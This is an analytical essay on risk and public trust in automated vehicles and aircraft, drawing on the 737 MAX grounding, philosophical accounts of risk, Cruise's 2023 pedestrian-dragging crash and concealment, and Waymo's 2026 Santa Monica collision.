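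Regulators did not need to be that sure, because passengers could fly on other airliners. Grounding the MAX did not push them into a more dangerous way to travel, as giving up flying did in 2001, so even a 38% chance of a serious fault was a good reason to ground it. If the fleet had kept flying without a fix, it would have made about 360,000 more flights by the end of 2019. At four crashes per million flights, the chance of at least one more crash was about 76%. JACDEC, a German organisation that collects crash data, also thought another accident likely, according to DW.

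By the same reasoning, people should feel reassured once the record improves. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month review and a redesign of MCAS. The 2026 edition of Boeing's *Statistical Summary* shows only two fatal losses through 2025, at a rate that implies about 7.4 million flights. At the old rate of four per million, the roughly 7 million flights since the grounding would have produced about 28 crashes. Fortune (2019) cites a June 2019 survey in which 12% of respondents said that "no amount of safe operation" would ease their concerns about the MAX. That attitude was harmless while the aircraft was grounded, but anyone who still holds it is ignoring good evidence.

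### When one failure is evidence about the whole fleet

When a human driver runs a red light, the police learn very little about the other drivers in the city. When every vehicle runs the same software, a fault in one is normally in all of them. That is why the FAA could use one crash to forecast the risk to 4,800 aircraft, most of which Boeing had not yet built. In such cases people are right to give an accident the high signal value that Slovic described.

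A failure in one aircraft is also evidence about others with identical hardware. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the next day the FAA grounded the MAX 9s that had the same kind of panel.

Even when we know that every unit has a fault, we still have to estimate how often the fault will cause harm. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew that the whole fleet had the MCAS fault, but it was too confident that crews would cope. The number of crashes also depends on how much the fleet drives or flies. Suppose a driving fault causes one crash every 10 million miles. A single human driver with that fault would probably never crash because of it, but a driverless fleet that covers 50 million miles a quarter, as Waymo's did in spring 2026, would have about five such crashes a quarter.

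The inference also depends on whether other units share the cause. In January 2025 a CRJ-700 regional jet collided with a US Army helicopter while approaching an airport near Washington, and 67 people died. The collision gives passengers little reason to avoid other CRJ-700s. The following November the left engine came off a 34-year-old MD-11 cargo jet during take-off. This suggests a risk to other MD-11s if age has weakened the same parts in them, but much less so if the damage was limited to that aircraft. Sometimes nobody knows whether other units share the cause. When Boeing published its summary in April 2026, safety experts still classed the cause of the Air India Flight 171 Boeing 787 crash as unknown or undetermined.

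Driverless cars have both kinds of crash. When a Waymo hit a pole in Phoenix, the crash revealed a fault in every Waymo car. The January 2025 crash in San Francisco, in which a speeding driver hit a waiting Waymo, revealed almost nothing about Waymo's software.

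## Two equally likely bombs: philosophical accounts of risk

People worry about a shared software fault partly because it may cause more crashes than anyone has counted so far. But suppose everyone knew exactly how many people such a fault killed, and ordinary bad luck killed just as many. On the statistical notion of safety, the two would be equally bad. Some philosophers disagree because they think two equally likely harms can carry different risks.

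### Pritchard's example

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in *Risk* (2015), imagines that an evil scientist has hidden a large bomb in a populated area, where nobody can find it in time. In one version, the bomb explodes only if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery, a chance of about 1 in 14 million. In the other, it explodes only if three things all happen: the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs (two kilometres); Accrington Stanley, the worst team left in the FA Cup, beats Manchester United, the best, by at least ten goals; and the Queen spontaneously speaks a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the chance of all three is also 1 in 14 million.

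He thinks the lottery bomb is clearly much riskier than the coincidence bomb, and that anyone forced to choose should prefer the coincidence bomb. If he is right, risk can't simply be probability.

One problem is that the stipulated odds are hard to believe. Ebert, Smith and Durbach report in *Varieties of Risk* (2020) that a bookmaker offered them 5,000 to 1 against a similar ten-goal upset. If each of the three events had those odds and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 1 in 125 billion, and the lottery bomb would be about 9,000 times as likely to explode. People who prefer the coincidence bomb may therefore be judging by probability after all. They may also find a lottery draw easier to imagine.

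Ebert and colleagues put the example to 105 British people with no background in philosophy. When asked which bomb they would rather face, 55 chose the coincidence bomb, 17 chose the lottery bomb and 33 had no clear preference. But when asked which had the higher risk of exploding, 61 said the risks were equal, 34 said the lottery bomb and 10 said the coincidence bomb. Of the 55 who preferred the coincidence bomb, 21 still rated the risks as equal.

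Most people did not share Pritchard's judgement about risk, though a third did, which is a lot to dismiss as a mistake. The description stated the same odds for both bombs, which may have encouraged people to answer "equal". The researchers also asked only about risk, and people might have answered differently if asked about safety.

### Probability, closeness and normalcy

On the probabilistic account, the risk of an event is how likely it is, given the available evidence. Engineers usually multiply this by the severity of the harm, but the two bombs would do the same damage, so their risks are equal on either measure.

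Pritchard's alternative is the modal account, on which risk depends on how little would have to change for the harm to happen. Philosophers picture "possible worlds", complete ways things might have been, ordered by how closely they resemble the actual world, and the risk depends on the closest world in which the harm occurs. The lottery bomb would explode if a few coloured balls fell differently, whereas the coincidence bomb would explode only if a horse race, a football match and a royal speech all went very differently.

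In *In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (2022), Pritchard uses this account to explain why people want safeguards. If a nuclear power station has only one safety system, a disaster may be just one failure away, even if that failure is very unlikely. A second system that takes over when the first fails makes a disaster more remote as well as less likely. The original MCAS software on the 737 MAX looks risky by this reasoning, because a single sensor fault left only the pilots to prevent a crash.

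Ebert and colleagues propose a third possibility, the normic account, on which the risk of a harm is greater the less abnormal the harm would be. An event is abnormal if it needs a special explanation, which is different from being rare. Any particular set of lottery numbers is rare, but some set has to come up, so the result needs no special explanation. If the lights in a house start to flicker, there has to be a reason, such as bad wiring. A ten-goal win for Accrington Stanley would also need explaining, so the lottery bomb is again the riskier one.

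Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, compares a version of Russian roulette with making toast. A man picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers at random, knowing that one holds a single bullet. He spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing the neighbour is 1 in 600,000. Making toast could also kill a neighbour by starting a fire, though the chance is far smaller. With enough revolvers, the game would be less likely to kill than making toast, yet it would still be wrong, and a bystander could still use force to stop it.

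Smith argues that the bullet has to be in some chamber, so the neighbour's death is one of the normal outcomes of the game. A fatal fire from making toast would need a special explanation, such as faulty wiring and a failure to raise the alarm. He tentatively links this difference to responsibility. The person making toast would be only partly responsible for the death, because it would also depend on things outside their knowledge and control, while the man with the revolver would be fully responsible.

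### Two fleets with the same death rate

The philosophers' examples are mostly bombs, toasters and court cases. Helmreich and Pritchard come closest to traffic in *Against the Odds*, where they argue for a modal understanding of due care, the standard for judging whether someone such as a speeding ambulance driver was negligent. None of these works compares driverless fleets, so the comparison below extends their accounts to a new case.

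Suppose two driverless fleets each kill one person per 100 million miles, slightly below the American average, and all the victims are pedestrians. In the freak-accident fleet, every death requires several unrelated mishaps. For example, a lorry sheds its load, and the car swerves around the debris just as a pedestrian jumps back from it into the car's path. In the blind-spot fleet, the software very occasionally fails to respond to a person crossing in plain view, and the car hits them.

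On the probabilistic account, the two fleets are equally risky because each would kill about 100 people in 10 billion miles. On the modal account, the blind-spot fleet is riskier if its failures depend on something small, such as the angle of the light or the colour of a coat. Anyone who crosses in front of one of its cars is then a small change away from being killed. Several things would have to change at once for the freak-accident fleet to kill the same person.

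The normic account is harder to apply, because whether a crash needs explaining depends on what people already know. At first, a car that drives into a clearly visible person seems to need more explanation than almost any other crash, which would make the death abnormal and the risk low. Once people know that the software sometimes misses pedestrians, another such death needs no further explanation, just as nobody has to explain why the bullet was in one chamber and not another. A freak accident still needs its own explanation, even if there have been many others.

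On the normic account, the blind-spot fleet becomes high-risk when people learn of the fault, even if its death rate stays the same. This fits how people react to the first crash of a new kind and their relief after a repair. Once Waymo had fixed the fault behind the Phoenix pole crash, the old explanation no longer applied, so another crash like it would again be abnormal.

A pedestrian who knows that the death rates are equal may therefore still have a consistent reason to prefer crossing in front of the freak-accident fleet. Ebert and colleagues think that people may have more than one legitimate notion of risk. They also suggest that how easily people can imagine an event may be a proper way to judge how normal it is, because events that need a lot of explaining are hard to imagine. Psychologists usually treat this ease of imagining as a fallible shortcut for judging probability.

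This doesn't justify every fear. Ebert and colleagues distinguish between applying a standard badly and using the wrong standard for the situation, and people can still make either mistake. The normic account does little to justify the choice of Americans who drove instead of flying after September 2001, since a hijacking needs much more explanation than a car crash does.

### What happens over billions of miles

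Closeness is difficult to measure. Most people would agree that a lottery draw could easily have gone differently, but it is much less obvious whether different light is a smaller change than a burst tyre. The philosopher Di Yang argues that modal accounts depend on probability and ultimately reduce to it. If so, closeness adds nothing to a good estimate of the odds. Engineers can model whether an attentive driver would have avoided a crash, but this doesn't measure closeness, because a good driver might avoid a freak accident but not a common one.

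Ebert and colleagues raise another objection to the modal account. In their example, a householder is about to drill into a wall in a 1970s house in Western Australia and wonders whether it contains asbestos. No possible world is closer to the actual world than the actual world, so if the wall does contain asbestos, the modal risk is as high as it can be, whatever the evidence suggests. The householder can correctly call the risk low only if the wall has no asbestos, and they don't know whether that is the case.

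Pritchard replies that this confuses the actual risk with a reasonable estimate of it. People often have to estimate objective facts from limited information, and the householder can reasonably judge asbestos a remote possibility and still be wrong. O'Sullivan and Mace (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, side with Smith's answer that if a low modal risk means the harm won't happen, it is reasonable to judge the risk low only if it is also reasonable to believe the harm won't happen.

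That condition is easy to meet for one taxi ride but impossible for a large fleet. A regulator that expects 100 deaths in 10 billion miles can't reasonably believe there will be none. If both fleets kill someone over that distance, both have the maximum modal risk of causing a death, and the account no longer distinguishes between them.

The normic account avoids this problem, because abnormal things do sometimes happen, but it doesn't add up risks properly. Suppose the freak-accident fleet has 1,000 kinds of fatal accident, each happening once in 100 billion miles. Together they kill someone every 100 million miles. But on the normic account, the combined risk of death is no higher than the risk from the least abnormal kind, so it would still be low even if there were a million kinds.

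Ebert and colleagues call this pattern "checklist reasoning". A commuter reasons this way when she decides that because a breakdown and a traffic jam are each a low risk, being late is a low risk too. The inference fails for probabilities. The chance of rolling a five is one in six, and so is the chance of a six, but the chance of rolling one or the other is one in three. Ebert and colleagues see the popularity of checklist reasoning as a reason to consider other notions of risk, though they accept that the practices may need reform. Engineers who approve a car hazard by hazard, as ISO 26262 allows, reason similarly. For a fleet, the total risk from all hazards determines how many people die, which is a good argument for changing the practice.

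Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson press the objection that risks add up, and they propose a theory that combines closeness with the share of possible worlds that contain the harm. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, replies that the normic theory can avoid their criticisms to an extent if it is interpreted differently, especially on what it means for a risk to be maximal.

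Ebert and colleagues also describe a bomb that explodes only if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 are drawn. The chance is about 1 in 1.1 billion, 80 times lower than for the original lottery bomb. But those numbers could still easily come up, and nobody would need to explain it if they did. On both the modal and the normic accounts, the two lottery bombs therefore seem equally risky, which is hard to accept.

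The same problem would arise if engineers made the blind-spot failure 80 times rarer without eliminating it. That fleet would then kill one or two people in 10 billion miles instead of 100. But if a small change could still cause the failure, and everyone knew about the fault, neither the modal nor the normic risk of the failure would have fallen. A regulator guided only by closeness or normalcy would still choose the freak-accident fleet, which would kill nearly 100 more people over the same distance.

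### The defenders' replies

Smith accepts a similar result in one of his own examples. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming the neighbour who shares it, or in a river with a million people downstream. Each of those people has a one in a million chance of being harmed, so the chance that at least one of them will be harmed is nearly two in three. But if a high fence and trespass laws keep people away from the river, any injury there would need a special explanation. A right not to face high normic risk would then favour the river, even if the probabilities stayed the same. Smith replies that people who find this unacceptable can still believe in the right, but should conclude that something other than individual rights decides the case.

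He treats both normic and probabilistic risk as legitimate, and agrees that doubling the number of revolvers halves the probabilistic kind. His related paper *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* defends a theory of decision-making that uses normic risk to determine which possibilities people may ignore, and probability to weigh the rest. This would be a dangerous rule for approving cars, because if every freak accident were abnormal enough to ignore, the theory would leave out all 100 deaths. Nolte and colleagues note that driverless cars operate in a practically open world where some risk always remains, so most of a very safe fleet's deaths might be of this kind. *Three conceptions of risk* rejects both alternatives more generally, arguing that the way they handle uncertainty and change makes them unacceptable in any theory of how people should decide.

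O'Sullivan and Mace argue that normic risk is the core of the ordinary concept of risk because it is useful to people with limited information. They imagine a woman deciding whether to run a marathon. About 1 in 100,000 runners die of cardiac arrest during or soon after the race, but she would struggle to adjust that figure for her age, sex and health, and she may have an undetected heart condition. She can more easily tell that, given what she knows, her death would need a special explanation.

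A pedestrian can learn little about her own risk from a fleet's death rate, because it covers many streets and situations unlike hers. But that average is the figure a regulator needs, because a regulator decides on behalf of everyone who will encounter the cars.

Regulators still have a practical reason to ask what kind of accident causes the deaths. One repair could prevent every death in the blind-spot fleet, whereas preventing one of the 1,000 kinds of freak accident would save one life in 100 billion miles. If the death rates are equal, a regulator can prefer the freak-accident fleet without accepting more deaths. If that fleet kills more people, someone has to decide how many extra deaths the preference justifies, and can't derive that number from closeness or normalcy.

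## The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, had its worst crash in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped, but a software fault then made the crash much worse by causing the car to move off again with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 General Motors abandoned the business.

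Cruise withheld the worst part of the crash from regulators and the press, so it is hard to tell how much of the reaction was to the driving. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that one shocking crash can outweigh a good safety record.

### The crash second by second

In January 2024, Cruise released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines from both documents. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

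| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing beyond the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, in front of a Nissan, because oncoming traffic blocks her way | about 15 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 |
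| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer away | 19.1 |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again | up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her 20 feet | 0 |

The software tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly until they collided. It predicted paths for them that were consistent with the two colliding, but it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path. After the Nissan hit her, the software lost track of her, and the car braked only because it detected an unidentified object in the road ahead.

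The car moved off again because the software had recorded the impact in the wrong place. Just before the collision, its laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, sticking out to one side, so the software classed the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to stay where it was after a frontal impact but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept this as a place to stop. One of its cameras had her legs in view the whole time, but the car finally stopped because her body was making a wheel slip. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

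### Koopman's five points

In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, an essay for general readers, Koopman lists five points at which the Cruise car could have done better.

First, the Cruise car sped up while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to take due care near a pedestrian on a crossing, and to slow down or do whatever else is needed to keep the pedestrian safe. Koopman thinks the car probably broke this rule even though she was crossing against the signal. The Nissan's driver made the same mistake.

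Second, the Cruise car did not respond when the Nissan hit the pedestrian a few feet away. Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", but Koopman considers it quite foreseeable that a car will knock a pedestrian into the next lane. Third, the Cruise car braked late. It would have avoided the collision by braking the moment she landed in its lane, but it took another half second. No human driver could have reacted that fast.

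Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. It allowed two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a halt, which together exceed the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts. But adding these times underestimates the driver's chance of stopping, because a braking car takes longer to reach the pedestrian than one travelling at full speed. Exponent calculated that a driver could avoid the impact by braking as late as 0.78 seconds beforehand, which left about 2.1 seconds to respond to the Nissan's collision. According to Exponent, drivers usually respond to a hazard they expect in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. Someone who had already noticed a woman stranded in the next lane might therefore have stopped in time, while a driver taken by surprise probably would not. Engineers now study such questions with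 reference driver models, which simulate an attentive driver.

Koopman's fourth point is that neither the car nor Cruise's remote staff called the emergency services, although the staff had video of the collision. A bystander called about two minutes later. A human driver in shock might also have left the call to someone else.

Fifth, the car moved off with a woman underneath it, and Koopman expects people to find this the hardest to forgive. Exponent, which Cruise was paying, agreed that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The car could have avoided dragging her by staying where it was, whereas avoiding the first collision took foresight or very fast reactions. A human driver would have seen her on the bonnet and felt the wheel go over her. The car requested help from Cruise's remote centre in Arizona, but moved off a twentieth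 of a second after stopping, before anyone could answer. Koopman suspects that Cruise wanted its cars to clear the lane quickly because people had complained so much about them blocking traffic.

The Nissan's driver fled, and the police had still not caught them when Koopman wrote about the case in 2024. A statistical benchmark of human driving includes drivers who flee, but people who judge crashes one at a time compare the automated car with a driver who would have stopped and got out.

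### Would I have avoided it?

Koopman predicts that people will judge each crash separately, by asking whether they would have avoided it, and will give the cars almost no credit for lives saved elsewhere. He thinks companies encourage this by advertising their cars as safer than human drivers, because people then test that claim against each crash in the news. He still considers positive risk balance an important measure, but only as a minimum.

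He imagines that driverless cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 40, but that all 40 are horrific and would look deliberate if a human had been driving. He concedes that people might accept this because the benefit is great, and thinks they may become more forgiving if the data eventually show that the cars are ten or a hundred times safer. If the cars are only twice as safe, he expects a growing number of damaging headlines as fleets expand.

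Koopman asks readers which of the five failures bothers them most and guesses that they will pick the last, but his essay offers no survey evidence for this. His account is plausible, and if it is right, the public will hold driverless cars to a very high standard, because many people overrate their own driving and everyone reading the news already knows how the crash ended. But using that standard to decide whether to allow driverless cars would mean ignoring the 39,960 people who survive in his example.

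Judging safety crash by crash is easier to defend as a way to find faults. A mistake that any reasonable driver would have avoided suggests that the software lacks something basic, and Cruise had the same software in 950 cars. Judging each crash also matches how the law treats negligence. In his talk *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2024) noted that a good record does not entitle anyone to run a red light, and he listed avoiding negligent driving as one of several requirements for safety.

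### Cruise's first million miles

At the time of the crash, Cruise was publishing figures that made its cars look much safer than human drivers. The cars had completed their first million driverless miles by February 2023. In a blog post about that record, Cruise claimed 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in similar conditions and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. Days before the crash, Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* raised these figures to 65% and 74%. It also claimed 94% fewer collisions in which the Cruise car was the main contributor.

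The figures rose because Cruise had a more precise human benchmark, described in its paper *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers recorded 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving in San Francisco and estimated a rate of 64.9 crashes per million miles. In some ways this was better than police reports, because instruments in the cars could detect minor crashes that nobody reported. The drivers were also doing the same kind of work as Cruise's cars, in the same city.

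Cruise's cars had 36 collisions in their first million miles, only 45% below the benchmark. To reach a 65% reduction, Cruise must have counted only about 23 of them. It said it had tried to count only collisions that the instruments in the human-driven cars would have detected. To assign responsibility, it judged its own cars' collisions case by case but assumed that human drivers were the main contributors to half of theirs.

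The claim about injury risk is based on even fewer crashes. The benchmark was 11.8 per million miles, so a 74% reduction means Cruise had about three. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could have been anywhere from 25% to 95%. The human data classed every crash with a pedestrian or cyclist as severe. In five of Cruise's 36 collisions, a pedestrian or cyclist touched a stationary Cruise car. Including these could raise Cruise's count to eight, which is too many to show a reduction with any confidence. However, the instruments in the human-driven cars may have missed such light contacts. Cruise acknowledged that its record was only beginning to gain statistical power, but still called the evidence "compelling".

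One severe crash hardly changes such a record. By October 2023, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles. If their crash rate had stayed the same as in the first million, they would have had about 15 crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, compared with 59 for the human drivers. Adding the October crash makes 16, which lowers the reduction from 74% to 73%. This calculation counts a minor injury the same as dragging someone down a street. Cruise had one crash as severe as the October one in those five million miles, which is compatible with a true rate between one every 900,000 miles and one every 200 million.

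The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that grounding was not justified, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case". But they could not tell from the overall record how soon such a crash would happen again, and after five million miles of driving they could not rule out another within the next million.

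Cruise had a better estimate after three weeks of simulations and checks of past driving data. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision in which the fault risked serious injury would occur, on average, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drove as much as Waymo's did in spring 2026 would have 2 to 20 of these collisions a year. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers have a crash with a serious injury or death about once every 4.7 million miles. A fleet that was otherwise very safe could therefore keep this fault and still meet positive risk balance, but hardly anyone would call the remaining risk reasonable.

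### What Cruise withheld

More than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Notes for the meeting with NHTSA called it the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise planned to play the full 45-second video and wait for questions. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to NHTSA or the California DMV, and a bad internet connection interrupted the video. The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which version Cruise had shown. City police, fire and transport officials saw the full video that day and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

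Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. Reporters saw a video that ended before it, and Cruise's press team told them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The team kept using this statement after senior members knew it was false. *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise accepted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

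The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company stopped driverless operations everywhere. In November it recalled the software in all 950 cars. Vogt resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

The fines were small compared with the settlement and Cruise's losses. *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash* reports that the company paid $500,000 in the criminal case and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It paid another $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The injured woman reportedly settled for between $8 million and $12 million. With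 its fleet still out of service, Cruise lost $435 million in the third quarter of 2024 alone, according to The Verge Today's *Cruise robotaxi criminal fine falsify report pedestrian* (2024). Losses this large gave General Motors a commercial reason to withdraw, which it did that December. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise had ceased operations.

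### The driving or the concealment

All three fines were for what Cruise told the authorities or failed to tell them, not for the driving. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Koopman also thinks the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down.

The suspension order gives more weight to the driving. The California DMV (2023) lists the dragging as a separate ground because it indicated that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" after hitting a pedestrian. That would have been a good reason to suspend the permits even if Cruise had disclosed everything immediately. The three-week delay doesn't show which reason mattered more, since the DMV learned of the dragging and Cruise's silence about it at the same time.

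An earlier crash suggests how the DMV might have treated an honest company. On 17 August 2023, a Cruise car failed to give way to a fire engine with its lights and siren on, and the collision injured the car's passenger. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) describes how the DMV had Cruise halve its active fleet but let it keep operating. The October crash was much worse, so the DMV might have suspended the permits anyway. But Cruise had a repair ready by early November. If it had reported the dragging immediately and grounded its own cars, a suspension might have lasted months and left the company intact.

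The crash is therefore weak evidence for Koopman's prediction about the public. Regulators, prosecutors and General Motors decided what happened to Cruise, and they were responding to dishonesty as well as bad driving. The clearest sign of the public's own reaction is the coverage that appeared before anyone outside Cruise had reported the dragging. Cruise counted 165 news items and more than 2,500 social media mentions, its largest spike in coverage for any incident. But much of the early coverage omitted the Nissan and attributed the whole accident to the Cruise car, so the reaction doesn't show how people would have judged the facts.

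Concealment also gives people a reason to doubt the statistics. Outsiders had to rely on Cruise's own account of its collisions to check its claims about its first million miles, and the company later admitted to filing a false report about its worst collision. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) objected to talk of Cruise "rebuilding" trust because it implied that the company had once had it. The commentary argued that a better question was what Cruise had to do to earn trust, since people can trust a company that doesn't deserve it.

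Some of the distrust reached other companies. On the day of the suspension, San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated the city's demand that the Public Utilities Commission reverse its approval of unlimited expansion, which also covered Waymo. Waymo kept growing, and its total mileage without a human driver rose from 7.14 million at the end of that month (Kusano, 2023) to 271 million by June 2026. The AAA found fewer Americans afraid to ride in a driverless car in 2025 than in 2023, so there is no sign of a lasting rise in fear across the country.

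## The Santa Monica crash of January 2026 and what a good driver would have done

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that an attentive human driver would have hit her too, and at more than twice the speed. It got this figure by simulating that driver with a reference driver model. The claim is plausible, but the simulation starts from the car's own speed when the child appeared, so it can't show whether a good driver would already have slowed down.

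### A crash at the morning drop-off

The fullest public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate carmakers. According to the report, the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school at about 8:30 a.m. It turned left and drove north with nobody inside. On the other side of the road, five vehicles were queuing at the stop sign. The child got out of the last one and ran into the road through the gap in front of it, where a tall Chevrolet Suburban hid her from the approaching Waymo.

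The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and her injuries were too minor to need an ambulance. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the pedestrian, and that a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB has confirmed the 17 mph but has not published an impact speed, so the other two figures come only from Waymo.

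The car behaved much better after the impact than the Cruise car in San Francisco did. It stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane while a remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services. The worker directed it to the kerb only later.

On 28 January, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 cars. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency wants to know whether the car used "appropriate caution" in those surroundings, whether it kept to the speed limits and how it behaved after the impact. It also asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones, children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains these questions but not the answers.

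By early December 2026 neither agency had published a conclusion. In November NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars over school-bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### How half a second changes the impact

To estimate what a human would have done, engineers first reconstruct the positions and speeds of everyone involved. They decide when the danger became visible, add a response time, apply a braking pattern and calculate the speed at impact. They then use published injury curves to convert that speed into a probability of serious injury. Waymo released only the speeds for the Santa Monica crash.

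The company didn't name the model it used, but it was probably NIEON, its established model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 study by four Waymo employees, including Scanlon and Kusano, this driver's deceleration rises at 30 m/s³ until it reaches 8.3 m/s², which takes 0.28 seconds. The researchers took both values from recordings of human crashes and near-crashes.

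Waymo hasn't published how far away the child was when she came into view, so this calculation assumes 10 metres. At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, a driver who takes one second to respond has 2.4 metres left to brake. The car covers 2.0 of those metres while the braking builds up, and slows to 6.45 metres per second. It brakes fully over the last 0.4 metres, so its speed *v* at impact satisfies *v*² = 6.45² − 2 × 8.3 × 0.4, which gives 5.9 metres per second, or 13 mph.

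| Response time (seconds) | Distance covered before braking (metres) | Distance left (metres) | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 6.2 | none: stops 1.7 metres short |
| 0.75 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 4 mph |
| 1.0 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 13 mph |
| 1.25 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 17 mph |

Responding after 0.5 seconds instead of 1.0 avoids what would have been a 13-mph impact. At such short distances, most of the slowing happens in the last few metres, so a small delay leaves almost no room for it.

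At the same braking values, a car travelling at 17 mph needs about 4.1 metres to slow to 6 mph and about 2.1 metres to slow to 14 mph. At 17 mph, it covers the 2-metre difference in a quarter of a second. If the car and the hypothetical human driver braked equally hard, the whole advantage Waymo claims came from the car braking about a quarter of a second earlier.

### Choosing the response time

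People respond faster to some dangers than to others, and NIEON is designed to account for this. For each scenario, analysts mark the moment when the first surprising evidence appears and the moment when the danger is clear. Waymo calls the time between them the ramp-up time. The model's response time is a fixed amount plus the ramp-up time times a multiplier. Waymo estimates the fixed amount and the multiplier from recordings of drivers who were watching the road.

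Raising or lowering the fixed amount makes the imaginary driver slower or quicker to react. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares this to choosing a different percentile of human drivers. Waymo picks the value it thinks is strict enough to ensure the absence of unreasonable risk, so the model includes the company's judgement about how good a driver has to be.

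UN Regulation 157, the international rule for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, uses a simpler model of a human driver. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and the braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach its maximum of about 7.6 m/s². In the example above, this driver would hit the child at between 16 and 17 mph, having hardly begun to slow. The model was not designed for children on city streets, but the result shows that a company can make its car look better by comparing it with a driver who reacts more slowly.

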